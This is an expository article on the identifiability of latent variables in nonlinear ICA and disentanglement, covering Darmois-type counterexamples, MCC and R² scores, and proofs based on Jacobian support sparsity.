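# Identifiability of latent variables from observations, and the conditions on the Jacobian used to prove it

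## What it means to recover latent variables, and why observations alone do not settle them

A statistical model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its unknown quantities, perhaps up to some harmless ambiguity. Whether a model is identifiable is hardest to settle when it has latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that shape the observations, such as the abilities behind a set of test answers or the factors behind a collection of images. People who fit such models usually interpret the learned variables, calling one "verbal ability" or "lighting". That interpretation is safe only if every other model that fits equally well contains the same variable, and without further assumptions this is false.

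A camera photographs a ball on a table under a single lamp. The ball's position along the table, z₁, and the lamp's brightness, z₂, determine each picture. If z is this pair and x is the list of pixel values, then x = f(z), where the observation map f describes how the optics turn the scene into a picture. (Papers also call f the mixing function, the generator or the decoder.) A learner is given many pictures, but not z or f. It fits a model with its own latent variables ẑ and map f̂ until the generated pictures have the same distribution as the real ones. Does ẑ₁ then represent the ball's position?

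### Models that fit equally well

Two models are observationally equivalent when they give the same probability distribution over observations, so no amount of data can distinguish them. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions over the observations, and illustrates this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, infinitely many tosses would determine it. But if a computer draws a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads whenever the number is at least zero, the probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. The tosses therefore can't determine μ and σ individually. For example, a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same probability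 of heads as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4.

So identifiability is a property of the model, regardless of the algorithm used to fit it, and it concerns what can be recovered from infinite data. The accuracy of an estimate from a finite sample is a separate question.

Observations usually can't determine the latent variables uniquely, since they don't determine, for example, which variable should be numbered 1. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines identifiability relative to a stated ambiguity. A class of models is identifiable if any two models in it that agree on the observations are the same up to that ambiguity. A learner that fits the observations perfectly must then recover the true model up to the same ambiguity, but this is guaranteed only if the true model lies in the assumed class.

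### How much ambiguity remains

The weakest useful result recovers the latent variables up to an arbitrary invertible map, ẑ = h(z), which *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) calls subspace identifiability. ẑ then contains all the information about the ball and the lamp, but each learned number may depend on both.

Block identifiability is stronger. Suppose the ball can move in two directions and the lamp has both a brightness and a colour. A learner with block identifiability separates the two ball variables from the two lamp variables, but may mix the variables within each group. Under linear identifiability, the learned representation equals the true latent vector up to an unknown invertible matrix, ẑ = Az. Some weighted sum of the learned variables then gives the ball's position in each direction exactly, although no single learned variable has to.

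Under component-wise identifiability, each learned variable is an invertible function of exactly one true latent variable, but their order is unknown. For example, ẑ₂ might be the ball's position on a stretched scale and ẑ₁ the logarithm of the brightness. For general nonlinear maps this is usually the best result available because, as Gresele and colleagues observe, independent variables stay independent when each is transformed separately. Stronger assumptions sometimes fix the scales as well, leaving only the order and signs undetermined, which is called recovery up to a signed permutation.

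These outcomes are only loosely ordered by strength. Recovering linear mixtures of position and brightness satisfies linear identifiability but not component-wise identifiability, while recovering the cube of each variable satisfies only the component-wise kind. Satisfying both means recovering the variables up to order and scale. This is one of the three standard classes that *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes in analyzing what a given evaluation score can detect.

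### The Jacobian, its support and the footprints

Most of the conditions that restore identifiability concern the Jacobian of the observation map. This matrix, J_f(z), has one row per observed variable and one column per latent variable. The entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative ∂xᵢ/∂zⱼ, the rate at which observed variable i changes as latent variable j changes, with the other latent variables held fixed.

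A small example with three latent and three observed variables shows the vocabulary at work. Let x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₂ + z₁²/2 and x₃ = z₂ + z₃. The Jacobian is:

| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | z₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The support of the Jacobian is the set of entries that are nonzero for at least one latent value, as *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) defines it. Here the support has five entries. The support at a single point can be smaller. For example, the entry linking x₂ to z₁ is zero at z₁ = 0, although x₂ depends on z₁ elsewhere. The footprint of a latent variable is the set of observed variables it affects, given by its column of the support: {x₁, x₂} for z₁, {x₂, x₃} for z₂ and {x₃} for z₃.

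In the photograph, the two kinds of support differ greatly. Moving the ball slightly changes only the pixels along its edges, so at any one position the ball's column of the Jacobian has few nonzero entries. Over all positions, the ball sweeps out a band of the image, which is its footprint.

A more basic question is whether f preserves all latent information near a point z, and it does if the Jacobian has full column rank there. Full column rank means that no nonzero direction v in latent space satisfies J_f(z)v = 0. Every small change in the latent variables then changes the observations to first order, and by the inverse function theorem f is one-to-one in a neighbourhood of z. The Jacobian in the example has determinant 1 everywhere, so it always has full rank. The Jacobian for the photograph does not have full column rank when the lamp is off, because all pixels are black wherever the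 ball lies and the position column is therefore zero.

The function f can fail to be one-to-one even if its Jacobian has full rank everywhere. For example, the map from an angle z to the point (cos z, sin z) has a nonzero derivative at every z, yet z and z + 2π give the same point. Identifiability theorems therefore usually assume global invertibility outright.

Even with that assumption, the rank of J_f does not determine which latent coordinates are the true ones. A change of latent coordinates multiplies J_f on the right by an invertible matrix, which preserves full column rank.

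### The identity behind the proofs

To see this, suppose that two invertible observation maps f and f̂ produce the same set of possible observations. Each observation x then has a true latent vector z and a learned one ẑ, with

f̂(ẑ) = x = f(z).

Since both maps are invertible on their common range, z is a function of ẑ. Substituting gives f̂(ẑ) = f(z(ẑ)). Now differentiate with respect to ẑⱼ. By the chain rule,

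∂f̂ᵢ/∂ẑⱼ = Σₖ (∂fᵢ/∂zₖ)(∂zₖ/∂ẑⱼ),

or, in matrix form,

J_f̂(ẑ) = J_f(z)·T, with T = ∂z/∂ẑ.

T is a square invertible matrix with one row per true latent variable and one column per learned one. It describes how the learned coordinates mix the true ones at each point. Each kind of ambiguity corresponds to a form of T.

| Recovery up to | Learned in terms of true | Form of T |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary invertible map | ẑ = h(z) | Any invertible matrix, changing from point to point |
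| Mixing within blocks | Each group of ẑ depends on one group of z | Invertible blocks, zeros elsewhere, after reordering |
| A linear map | ẑ = Az | The same invertible matrix at every point |
| Component-wise functions | ẑⱼ = hⱼ of one zₖ | One nonzero entry in each row and column |
| A signed permutation | ẑⱼ = ±zₖ | As above, with every nonzero entry equal to 1 or −1 |

A proof of component-wise identifiability usually works by showing that T has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. If the latent values form one connected region, it is enough to show this at each point separately, because the entries of T vary continuously and the nonzero positions could change only at a point where T stopped being invertible.

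Such proofs also need care because terms in the chain-rule sum can cancel. In the three-variable example, another model could use ẑ₁ = z₁, ẑ₂ = z₂ + z₃ and ẑ₃ = z₃, which gives x₁ = ẑ₁, x₂ = ẑ₂ − ẑ₃ + ẑ₁²/2 and x₃ = ẑ₂. The observation x₃ no longer depends on the third latent variable, because two terms in its sum cancel, but x₂ now does. Both Jacobians have five entries in their support, so counting nonzero entries does not identify the true coordinates.

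### Two Gaussians and a rotation

Suppose now that position and brightness, suitably scaled, are independent standard Gaussian variables. Rotate the latent plane by 45 degrees:

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each new variable has variance 1. Their covariance is (Var z₂ − Var z₁)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are independent, so ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are again independent standard Gaussians. The rival model uses a function f̂ that undoes the rotation and then applies f, so it produces the same pictures with the same frequencies. Its latent variables also satisfy every statistical assumption that the true ones satisfy, but each of them mixes the ball's position and the lamp's brightness equally.

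The same holds for rotation by any angle, not just 45 degrees, because the joint density of independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin, which rotation doesn't change. Factor analysts have known this problem for decades as factor rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues add a counting argument for linear models with n latent and n observed variables. A Gaussian distribution has only about n²/2 distinct covariances, too few to determine the n² entries of the mixing matrix. They also point out that many deep generative models assume Gaussian latent variables, so they have the same problem.

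### Why linear mixtures are easier

It has been known since the 1950s that if the observation map is linear, the latent variables can be identified by assuming that they are independent and not Gaussian. The resulting method, independent component analysis (ICA), is classically used to separate several voices recorded by several microphones.

Two independent variables, each spread evenly over the same interval centered at zero, fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond. Near the diamond's right-hand corner, the vertical coordinate must be close to zero, while in the middle it ranges widely. The rotated variables are therefore dependent, and a test of independence would detect the rotation.

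Suppose z₁ and z₂ have smooth densities, with logarithms g₁ and g₂. In the rotated coordinates, the joint log-density is g₁((ẑ₁ − ẑ₂)/√2) + g₂((ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/√2). If ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ were independent, this would split into a function of ẑ₁ plus a function of ẑ₂, and its mixed second derivative would be zero. That derivative equals (g₂″(z₂) − g₁″(z₁))/2, which is zero for every pair of values only if g₁″ and g₂″ equal the same constant. Both log-densities are then quadratic, so both variables are Gaussian.

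Hyvärinen and colleagues make the same argument in any dimension. After standardising the data, one may take the mixing matrix A to be orthogonal. Independence of the outputs then requires A to turn one diagonal matrix, with the second derivatives gᵢ″ on its diagonal, into another diagonal matrix. Non-Gaussianity lets one choose a point at which those diagonal entries all differ, and a matrix with distinct eigenvalues has unique eigenvectors apart from order and sign. So A can only reorder the latent variables and flip their signs. The argument still holds if one latent variable is Gaussian, but two Gaussian variables would have equal eigenvalues, so A could mix them by a rotation. The scales remain unknown unless one fixes the variances by convention.

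### Two ways to build a wrong answer

When the observation map is nonlinear, assuming that the latent variables are independent is not enough to identify them. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) and a fuller journal article the next year showed that there are always infinitely many solutions with independent latent variables unless the class of observation maps is restricted. These solutions differ in much more than the order and scale of the latent variables.

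One goes back to the statistician Georges Darmois in the early 1950s. Take two observed variables. Let ẑ₁ be the percentile of x₁, that is, the probability that the first variable is at most x₁. Let ẑ₂ be the percentile of x₂ among all observations that share the same x₁:

ẑ₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Within each such group, the percentile is uniform between 0 and 1. Its distribution therefore does not depend on x₁, so ẑ₂ is independent of ẑ₁. The same construction extends to more observed variables by conditioning each on all the earlier ones.

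The recipe does not use the true latent variables. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) describe the consequence as absurd, because any observed variable would qualify as an independent component if independence were the only criterion. If the observation consisted of two pixels, one pixel would count as a latent variable. One can also transform the observations before applying the recipe, so almost any function of the data qualifies. The percentiles can then be re-expressed to have the same individual distributions as the true latent variables, so even knowing those distributions exactly would not help a learner.

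We can test the construction on a case where the latent variables are known. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard Gaussians, with x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂. Given x₁, the variable x₂ has mean x₁/2 and variance 1/2. The construction therefore returns the percentiles of (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2, which are again the latent variables rotated by 45 degrees.

The other construction uses measure-preserving maps, which move individual latent values around while leaving their overall distribution unchanged. Gresele and colleagues give a family of such maps that convert each latent variable to its percentile, convert the percentile to the matching value of a standard Gaussian, rotate the result, and reverse the two conversions. Each map has the form F⁻¹∘Φ∘R∘Φ⁻¹∘F, where F and Φ are the cumulative distribution functions of the latent variables and the standard Gaussian, and R is the rotation. For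 two uniform variables and a 45-degree rotation, the latent point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) on the Gaussian scale, (0.91, −0.91) after the rotation, and (0.82, 0.18) after the conversions are reversed. The new variables are again uniform and independent, but each depends on both of the old ones. They also fill the same square as before, whereas a plain rotation would tilt it.

Dropping the assumption of independence does not help either. Darmois's construction produces independent variables even from dependent latent variables, and Gresele and colleagues conclude that, with independent samples and an unrestricted f, no fixed assumption about the latent distribution is sufficient to identify the latent variables. One can instead restrict f, for instance by requiring its Jacobian to have a sparse support that a rotation would fill in, or use further observations such as time or class labels.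 *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes the second approach as central to the field.

### The disentanglement experiments of 2018–2020

For about two decades, these results stayed mostly within the ICA literature. Meanwhile, machine-learning researchers were training networks without labels to produce "disentangled" representations, in which each learned variable would track one factor of variation. They often did not mention identifiability. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) questioned that work with a theorem and a very large experiment.

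Their theorem applies to any two or more independent latent variables with a density. It shows that infinitely many invertible maps preserve the distribution of those variables and have every partial derivative nonzero almost everywhere. A representation that is perfectly disentangled for one generative model is therefore completely entangled for another model that produces the same distribution of observations. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that infinite data would not help, and also that the theorem ignores structure that real images may have. Assumptions about that structure could still make the latent variables identifiable.

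For the experiment, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods at six regularisation strengths each, on seven image data sets, with 50 random seeds per setting. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a few numbers with a roughly Gaussian distribution and then reconstructs the image from them. The variants added penalties that mostly pushed the learned variables towards independence. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. When settings that had scored well on one data set were reused on another and judged by the same score, they matched or beat a randomly chosen model in only 59.3% of trials. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning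 of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covered more than 14,000 models on eight data sets, kept the theorem, and found that different scores did not always identify the same models as disentangled.

We would expect this variation between seeds if training settled on different members of a large set of equally good solutions. The variation does not prove that this happened, since ordinary optimisation difficulties also vary with the seed. The methods are now old, but the theorem has lasted, as has the habit it encouraged of stating one's assumptions.

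### Scoring recovery with MCC and R²

Researchers test identifiability claims on synthetic data, where the true latent variables are known and can be compared with the learned ones. The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces to Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016). To calculate it, researchers take the absolute correlation between each learned variable and each true one, find the one-to-one matching with the highest total, and average the matched correlations. A score of 1 means full recovery up to order, sign and scale.

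The usual score for linear identifiability is R², the share of variance explained when a linear regression predicts each true latent variable from all the learned ones. Under the 45-degree rotation, every learned variable has an absolute correlation of 1/√2 with every true one, so MCC is about 0.71, but R² is exactly 1. A high R² with a mediocre MCC suggests that the learned variables contain all the latent information in linearly mixed form.

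Both scores can also understate how well the latent variables were recovered. If a learned variable is the cube of a standard Gaussian latent variable, recovery is perfect in the component-wise sense, but the ordinary correlation is 3/√15, about 0.77. Rank correlation, which compares orderings instead of values, is 1, and papers on nonlinear models often use it.

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on artificial representations of known quality. MCC tends to be higher for mixed representations when the true latent variables are correlated. Suppose ẑ₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and ẑ₂ = z₁ + 2z₂. MCC is 0.89 if the latent variables are independent and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, though the mixing is the same. Joshi and colleagues derive that MCC for linearly mixed codes approaches 1 as the correlation between the latent variables approaches 1. The 45-degree rotation is an exception. One of its coordinates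 is the difference between the latent variables, and its correlation with each of them falls to zero in this limit, so MCC falls towards a half.

Small samples also inflate MCC, because the matching step picks the highest of many correlations that arise by chance. When there were half as many learned variables as samples, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83, while its R² stayed near zero. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once the number of learned variables reaches about a tenth of the number of samples. Testing a language model's 4,096 activation values on a few hundred texts far exceeds that limit. MCC also ignores unmatched variables, so a representation that kept only one of ten latent variables still scored 1.

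### Latent variables with a kink

The 1999 non-uniqueness result holds for unrestricted maps, but a recent theorem shows that a mild restriction can be enough to avoid it. Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, assume that f and its inverse are real analytic, meaning that near every point each function equals its Taylor series. Polynomials are real analytic, and so are networks with tanh activations. They also assume that the latent variables are independent draws from one known distribution whose log-density has a kink, such as the Laplace distribution with its sharp central peak. Under these assumptions, the latent variables are identifiable up to a signed permutation and a shift.

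The argument compares two ways of writing the same density. If the map h from true to learned latent variables preserves the distribution ρ, then

Σᵢ log ρ(zᵢ) − Σᵢ log ρ(ẑᵢ) = log |det J_h(z)|.

The right-hand side is analytic, so it has no kinks, and those on the left must cancel. For a Laplace distribution centred at zero, the kink at z₁ = 0 lies along a whole plane in latent space. To cancel it, some learned variable must have a kink on exactly that plane, and so must be constant along the plane. This matches each learned variable to one true variable, and comparing Taylor coefficients then fixes the scale. The theorem does not cover the measure-preserving maps of the 1999 result, since for a Laplace distribution the kink enters those maps through F and they are not analytic. Gaussian variables have no kink, and for them the rotation ambiguity remains.

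In simulations with 25 latent variables, Manring and Huang reached an MCC of 0.95 on one family of mixtures and 0.92 on another when the latent variables were Laplace, but 0.42 on both when they were Gaussian. The best match among 25 candidates has some correlation even when nothing is recovered, so 0.42 does not indicate partial success. With five latent variables on the first family, replacing tanh with a piecewise linear activation cut the score from 0.94 to 0.14.

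The theorem also covers a Laplace distribution with its tails cut off, but the method failed in that case, with an MCC of about 0.4. Manring and Huang had expected this because analytic functions on a bounded region can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, including the kinked measure-preserving maps. A network can therefore get arbitrarily close to a wrong answer while remaining analytic. They argue that the full Laplace distribution avoids this problem because its range is unbounded. But every finite sample is bounded, so the two cases probably differ only in degree, and the simulations are a better guide to practice than the theorem.

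### When the latent distribution is free

All of these results constrain the latent distribution. *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) instead leaves the latent distribution unrestricted and tightly specifies the observation model. The observations are p yes-or-no responses, such as answers to test questions. The probability of a yes on question j is σ(βⱼ + αⱼ·z), where σ is a known S-shaped curve, βⱼ sets how easy the question is, and αⱼ sets how strongly the answer depends on each latent variable in z.

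Exact identifiability provably fails for almost every parameter setting. If the parameters shift slightly in any direction, some altered latent distribution restores exactly the same distribution of answers. This is possible because there are only 2ᵖ possible answer sheets, so the observable distribution consists of finitely many numbers, whereas a latent density can vary in infinitely many ways. In one worked example, reweighting the latent density between −1 and 1 compensates for a small increase in a single βⱼ. Fixing the mean, the variance or any finite list of further moments does not prevent this.

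Even the number of latent variables cannot be determined exactly from observations, no matter how many respondents there are. A model with d + 1 latent variables, one of which has a weak enough effect on the answers, is observationally equivalent to a model with d latent variables and a suitably adjusted distribution.

The same paper shows that the ambiguity is tiny when there are many questions. If the parameters are bounded, the latent distribution has light tails, and every latent direction affects the answers, then two observationally equivalent parameter settings differ by at most C·exp{−c(log p)²}, where p is the number of questions and c and C are constants. This bound shrinks faster than any power of 1/p. In a simulation with one latent variable and six questions, changing the latent distribution could offset a change in the scale of the αⱼ only up to about 10⁻³⁴. With three latent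 variables, the ambiguity was larger but fell in the same way as p grew. The lack of exact identifiability therefore makes almost no practical difference when estimating question difficulties.

This ambiguity under rotation matters more to someone who wants to name the latent variables. Cui and Xu treat rotated versions of a parameter setting as identical when they measure differences between settings. Their general setting does not require the latent variables to be independent, so a rotated latent distribution is always as admissible as the original, whether or not it is Gaussian. Thousands of extra questions would determine the parameters to many decimal places up to a rotation, but would not determine the axes.

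## How a sparse pattern of dependencies can identify each latent variable

Rotating a set of independent Gaussian latent variables leaves their distribution unchanged, but it usually changes which latent variables affect which observations. If each observed variable depends on only a few of the true latent variables, most rotated versions need more dependencies to produce the same data. A learner could therefore choose, among the models that fit equally well, the one whose Jacobian has the fewest nonzero entries. In 2022 Zheng and colleagues gave conditions under which this choice recovers every latent variable, up to their order and a separate function applied to each. Their proof uses no labels or time stamps and assumes no particular shape for the latent distribution.

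### Six dependencies become eight

Suppose that x₁ depends on z₁ and z₂, x₂ on z₂ and z₃, and x₃ on z₁ and z₃, so the support of the Jacobian has six entries. A rival model with latent variables ẑ₁, ẑ₂ and ẑ₃ might mix the first two in both directions, so that z₁ and z₂ each depend on both ẑ₁ and ẑ₂. Or it might mix them in one direction only, so that z₁ depends on both but z₂ depends only on ẑ₂. In both cases z₃ = ẑ₃. Unless some effects cancel, the observed variables depend on the rival model's latent variables as follows.

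| | True model | One-way mixing | Two-way mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | z₁, z₂ | ẑ₁, ẑ₂ | ẑ₁, ẑ₂ |
| x₂ | z₂, z₃ | ẑ₂, ẑ₃ | ẑ₁, ẑ₂, ẑ₃ |
| x₃ | z₁, z₃ | ẑ₁, ẑ₂, ẑ₃ | ẑ₁, ẑ₂, ẑ₃ |
| Entries | 6 | 7 | 8 |

A proof has to show that every possible mixture raises the count, for any number of variables, and it has to deal with cancellation.

### The four assumptions

Suppose there are n latent and n observed variables. Let S be the support of the true Jacobian, |S| the number of entries in S, and Sᵢ its row i, the set of latent variables that affect xᵢ. Ŝ and Ŝᵢ are defined the same way for the learned model. As before, T = ∂z/∂ẑ, so J_f̂ = J_f·T. The theorem holds under the following assumptions.

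1. The observation map f is invertible, and both f and its inverse are smooth.
2. For every i, there are |Sᵢ| latent values z⁽ˡ⁾ at which the i-th rows of J_f span the whole space of vectors that are zero outside Sᵢ. There is also a fixed matrix T*, with the same support as T, such that row i of J_f(z⁽ˡ⁾)T* is zero outside Ŝᵢ at each of these values.
3. The learned Jacobian has no more nonzero entries than the true one: |Ŝ| ≤ |S|.
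4. For every latent variable k, there is a set Cₖ of observed variables that have only zₖ in common: ∩ Sᵢ = {k}, taken over all i in Cₖ.

Assumption 3 restricts the learner, not the process that generates the data. The true model fits the data with |S| nonzero entries, so a learner that finds the sparsest perfect fit uses at most |S| and always satisfies the assumption.

Assumption 2, the span condition, rules out cancellation in the theorem. If xᵢ = z₁ + z₂², row i of the Jacobian is (1, 2z₂). It equals (1, 0) at z₂ = 0 and (1, 2) at z₂ = 1, and these two vectors span the plane. If xᵢ = z₁ + z₂, the row is (1, 1) everywhere and spans only a line. The requirement on T* holds automatically when T is the same at every point, because T* can then be T itself. When T varies, the requirement restricts the rival model. Zheng and colleagues expect the whole condition to hold almost always, but this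 is disputable.

Assumption 4 is the intersection condition, which Zheng and colleagues call structural sparsity. The three-variable pattern satisfies it because x₁ and x₃ share only z₁, x₁ and x₂ share only z₂, and x₂ and x₃ share only z₃.

### The proof

Step 1 shows that no dependency can disappear. Suppose zⱼ affects xᵢ. By the span condition, some weighted sum of the i-th rows equals eⱼ, the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere:

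Σₗ αₗ J_f(z⁽ˡ⁾)ᵢ = eⱼ.

When we multiply both sides on the right by T*, the right-hand side becomes row j of T*, and every term on the left is zero outside Ŝᵢ. Row j of T* is therefore also zero outside Ŝᵢ. This means that if zⱼ affects xᵢ, every learned variable that zⱼ depends on also affects xᵢ.

One can check this for xᵢ = z₁ + z₂² and a constant T. The derivative of xᵢ with respect to ẑₖ is T₁ₖ + 2z₂T₂ₖ. If it is zero everywhere, setting z₂ = 0 gives T₁ₖ = 0, and setting z₂ = 1 then gives T₂ₖ = 0. For xᵢ = z₁ + z₂, the derivative is T₁ₖ + T₂ₖ, which is zero whenever T₁ₖ = −T₂ₖ, even if neither entry is zero.

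In step 2, T is invertible, so its determinant is not zero. The determinant is a sum of products ±T₁,σ(1)·T₂,σ(2)⋯Tₙ,σ(n), one for each permutation σ, so at least one of these products is not zero. For that permutation, each zⱼ depends on ẑ_σ(j). By step 1, ẑ_σ(j) affects every observed variable that zⱼ affects. After relabelling, the learned support therefore contains the true one, so a rival model has all the true dependencies and may have more.

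In step 3, the learned support contains the relabelled true support and has no more entries than it, so the two are equal. This determines which latent variables affect which observations, up to relabelling, without the intersection condition. *CausalWAM* (2026) applies the same argument to robots, with actions in place of observations, to recover which parts of a latent state each action depends on.

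Step 4 shows that each zⱼ depends on only one learned variable. Suppose zⱼ also depended on ẑ_σ(k), with k ≠ j. By step 1, ẑ_σ(k) would affect every observed variable that zⱼ affects, and since the supports match, so would zₖ. Any observed variables that all depend on zⱼ would then also all depend on zₖ, which contradicts the intersection condition. So each row of T has exactly one nonzero entry, and because T is invertible, so does each column.

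The support pools all latent values, so this matching can't change from one region of latent space to another.

### No footprint inside another

The intersection condition holds for every latent variable exactly when no footprint lies inside another or equals it. To check the condition for zₖ, it is enough to take Cₖ to be the whole footprint of zₖ, because every member of Cₖ must depend on zₖ and adding members never enlarges the intersection. The observed variables in this footprint all depend on zₖ and on any other latent variable whose footprint contains all of them. The intersection is therefore {k} exactly when no other footprint contains that of zₖ. Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity*, proved one direction of this equivalence, that the intersection condition rules out such inclusions, and objected that inclusions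 may be common in practice.

In the photograph of the ball and the lamp, for example, the lamp's brightness affects every pixel that the ball's position affects, so the ball's footprint lies inside the lamp's. A rival model could use the brightness as ẑ₂ and a mixture of position and brightness as ẑ₁. Changing ẑ₂ with ẑ₁ held fixed would then move the ball as well as change the light, but this would add no pixels to the footprint of ẑ₂. The number of nonzero entries would stay the same, so it can't be used to distinguish the true position from the mixture.

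Zheng and colleagues give their own example of failure, in which microphones record several animals in a safari park. If the microphones are close together, each picks up nearly every animal, so all the footprints coincide.

### Where independence matters

Zheng and colleagues state the theorem for independent latent variables, as is usual in ICA, but the proof does not use independence. It needs only two models that produce the same observations, so that T exists. The latent variables may therefore be correlated, as long as they can vary separately. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that the Jacobian support describes functional dependence, not statistical dependence. For example, a measurement can be a function of height alone even if height and weight are strongly correlated across people.

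The models fitted in the experiments still assign independent Gaussian distributions to the learned variables. Independence also matters in some results for linear maps.

### Gaussian latent variables and linear maps

Suppose x = Az, where the latent variables z are independent standard Gaussians. Choosing the sparsest A that gives the observed covariances could remove the rotation ambiguity. But the Jacobian of a linear map is the same everywhere, so any row with two or more nonzero entries fails the span condition. Zheng and colleagues therefore drop that condition and instead assume directly that the learned matrix involves no cancellation, which amounts to assuming the result of step 1. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

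The three-variable pattern shows how much this assumption has to exclude. Let x₁ = z₁ + z₂, x₂ = z₂ + z₃ and x₃ = z₁ + z₃. Each observed variable has variance 2, and each pair has covariance 1. The following model has the same covariances:

x₁ = 1.41ẑ₁,
x₂ = 0.71ẑ₁ + 1.22ẑ₂,
x₃ = 0.71ẑ₁ + 0.41ẑ₂ + 1.15ẑ₃.

It also has six nonzero coefficients, but ẑ₁ is an equal mixture of z₁ and z₂. This does not depend on special values of the true coefficients, since every covariance matrix of three variables has a triangular factor with at most six nonzero entries. The intersection condition holds here, but counting nonzero entries does not identify the latent variables.

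This rival is the linear case of Darmois's construction. For nonlinear maps, the construction also makes x₁ a function of ẑ₁, x₂ a function of ẑ₁ and ẑ₂, and x₃ a function of all three, so its Jacobian has six nonzero entries, the same number as the true model's. If the true map passes the spanning test, only the requirement on T* excludes this rival. The counts are equal only when the pattern is small or dense. With ten latent variables and two dependencies per observation, the triangular model has 55 nonzero entries and the true model has 20.

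For linear maps, Zheng and colleagues also give a stricter condition on the footprints that allows for cancellation. It covers models with more observed than latent variables, and assumes that the nonzero coefficients come from a continuous distribution. For every group C of two or more latent variables and every zₖ in the group, it requires

|union of the footprints in C| − rank(overlap(A_C)) > |footprint of zₖ|.

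To form overlap(A_C), take the columns of A that belong to C, replace each nonzero entry with 1 if its row contains another nonzero entry, and set all other entries to 0. Zheng and colleagues use the rank of this matrix as the largest number of rows in which a weighted sum of the columns can cancel. For two overlapping columns, the rank is 1, however many rows they share. The ratio of the two columns' entries differs from row to row, so a given weighting can cancel them in at most one shared row.

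The inequality then means that any mixture of columns has more nonzero entries than any single column in it. In the paper's illustration, three footprints cover seven observed variables and the overlap has rank 2, so at least five nonzero entries remain after any cancellation, which is more than the four in the first variable's footprint.

For two latent variables with overlapping footprints, the rank-of-overlap condition requires each to affect at least two observed variables that the other does not. This is stricter than requiring that neither footprint contain the other, and the three-variable pattern fails it because 3 − 1 is not greater than 2. Ng and colleagues proved that the condition always implies that no footprint lies inside another. They also showed that footprints may be nested if one uses the fact that the latent variables are uncorrelated and searches only among matrices that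 can be reordered into triangular form.

### More observations than latent variables

The main nonlinear theorem assumes equal numbers of observed and latent variables, but images have far more pixels than factors of variation. For nonlinear maps, Zheng and colleagues could use the rank-of-overlap condition to exclude only those rivals that are measure-preserving maps built from a rotation. A year later, *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) proved the full theorem for nonlinear maps with more observed than latent variables, replacing invertibility with the weaker assumption that f is one-to-one and its Jacobian has full column rank. T is still a square invertible matrix under this assumption, so the four steps work as before.

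Having more observed variables than latent ones also makes the intersection condition easier to satisfy. Zheng and Zhang generated 50 random patterns per setting, with each entry equally likely to be zero or nonzero. Few patterns satisfied the condition when the numbers of observed and latent variables were equal, but the share that did approached 100% as the number of observed variables grew.

The footprint version of the condition explains this result. One random footprint lies inside another with probability (3/4)ᵐ, where m is the number of observed variables, because each observed variable has a 1/4 chance of being in the first footprint but not the second. Ten latent variables form 90 ordered pairs, so the expected number of inclusions is about 5 with ten observed variables, 0.3 with twenty and 0.02 with thirty.

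Zheng and Zhang infer that the condition will almost always hold for photographs with millions of pixels. That would follow if each pixel were an independent random draw, but the same physics produces all the pixels in a photograph. In a higher-resolution photograph of the ball, the lamp still affects every pixel that the ball affects.

### From counting entries to an L1 penalty

Gradient-based training can't minimise a count, since a small change in a nonzero entry leaves the count unchanged. Entries of a trained network's Jacobian are also rarely exactly zero. Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, add that exact zeros may not exist in the true process either. In practice, researchers add a penalty to the training objective. In the autoencoder version that Nguyen and Fu describe, an encoder g and a learned map f̂ minimise the average of

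‖f̂(g(x)) − x‖² + λ·c(J_f̂(g(x))),

where c measures how far the Jacobian is from sparse and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The usual choice for c is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

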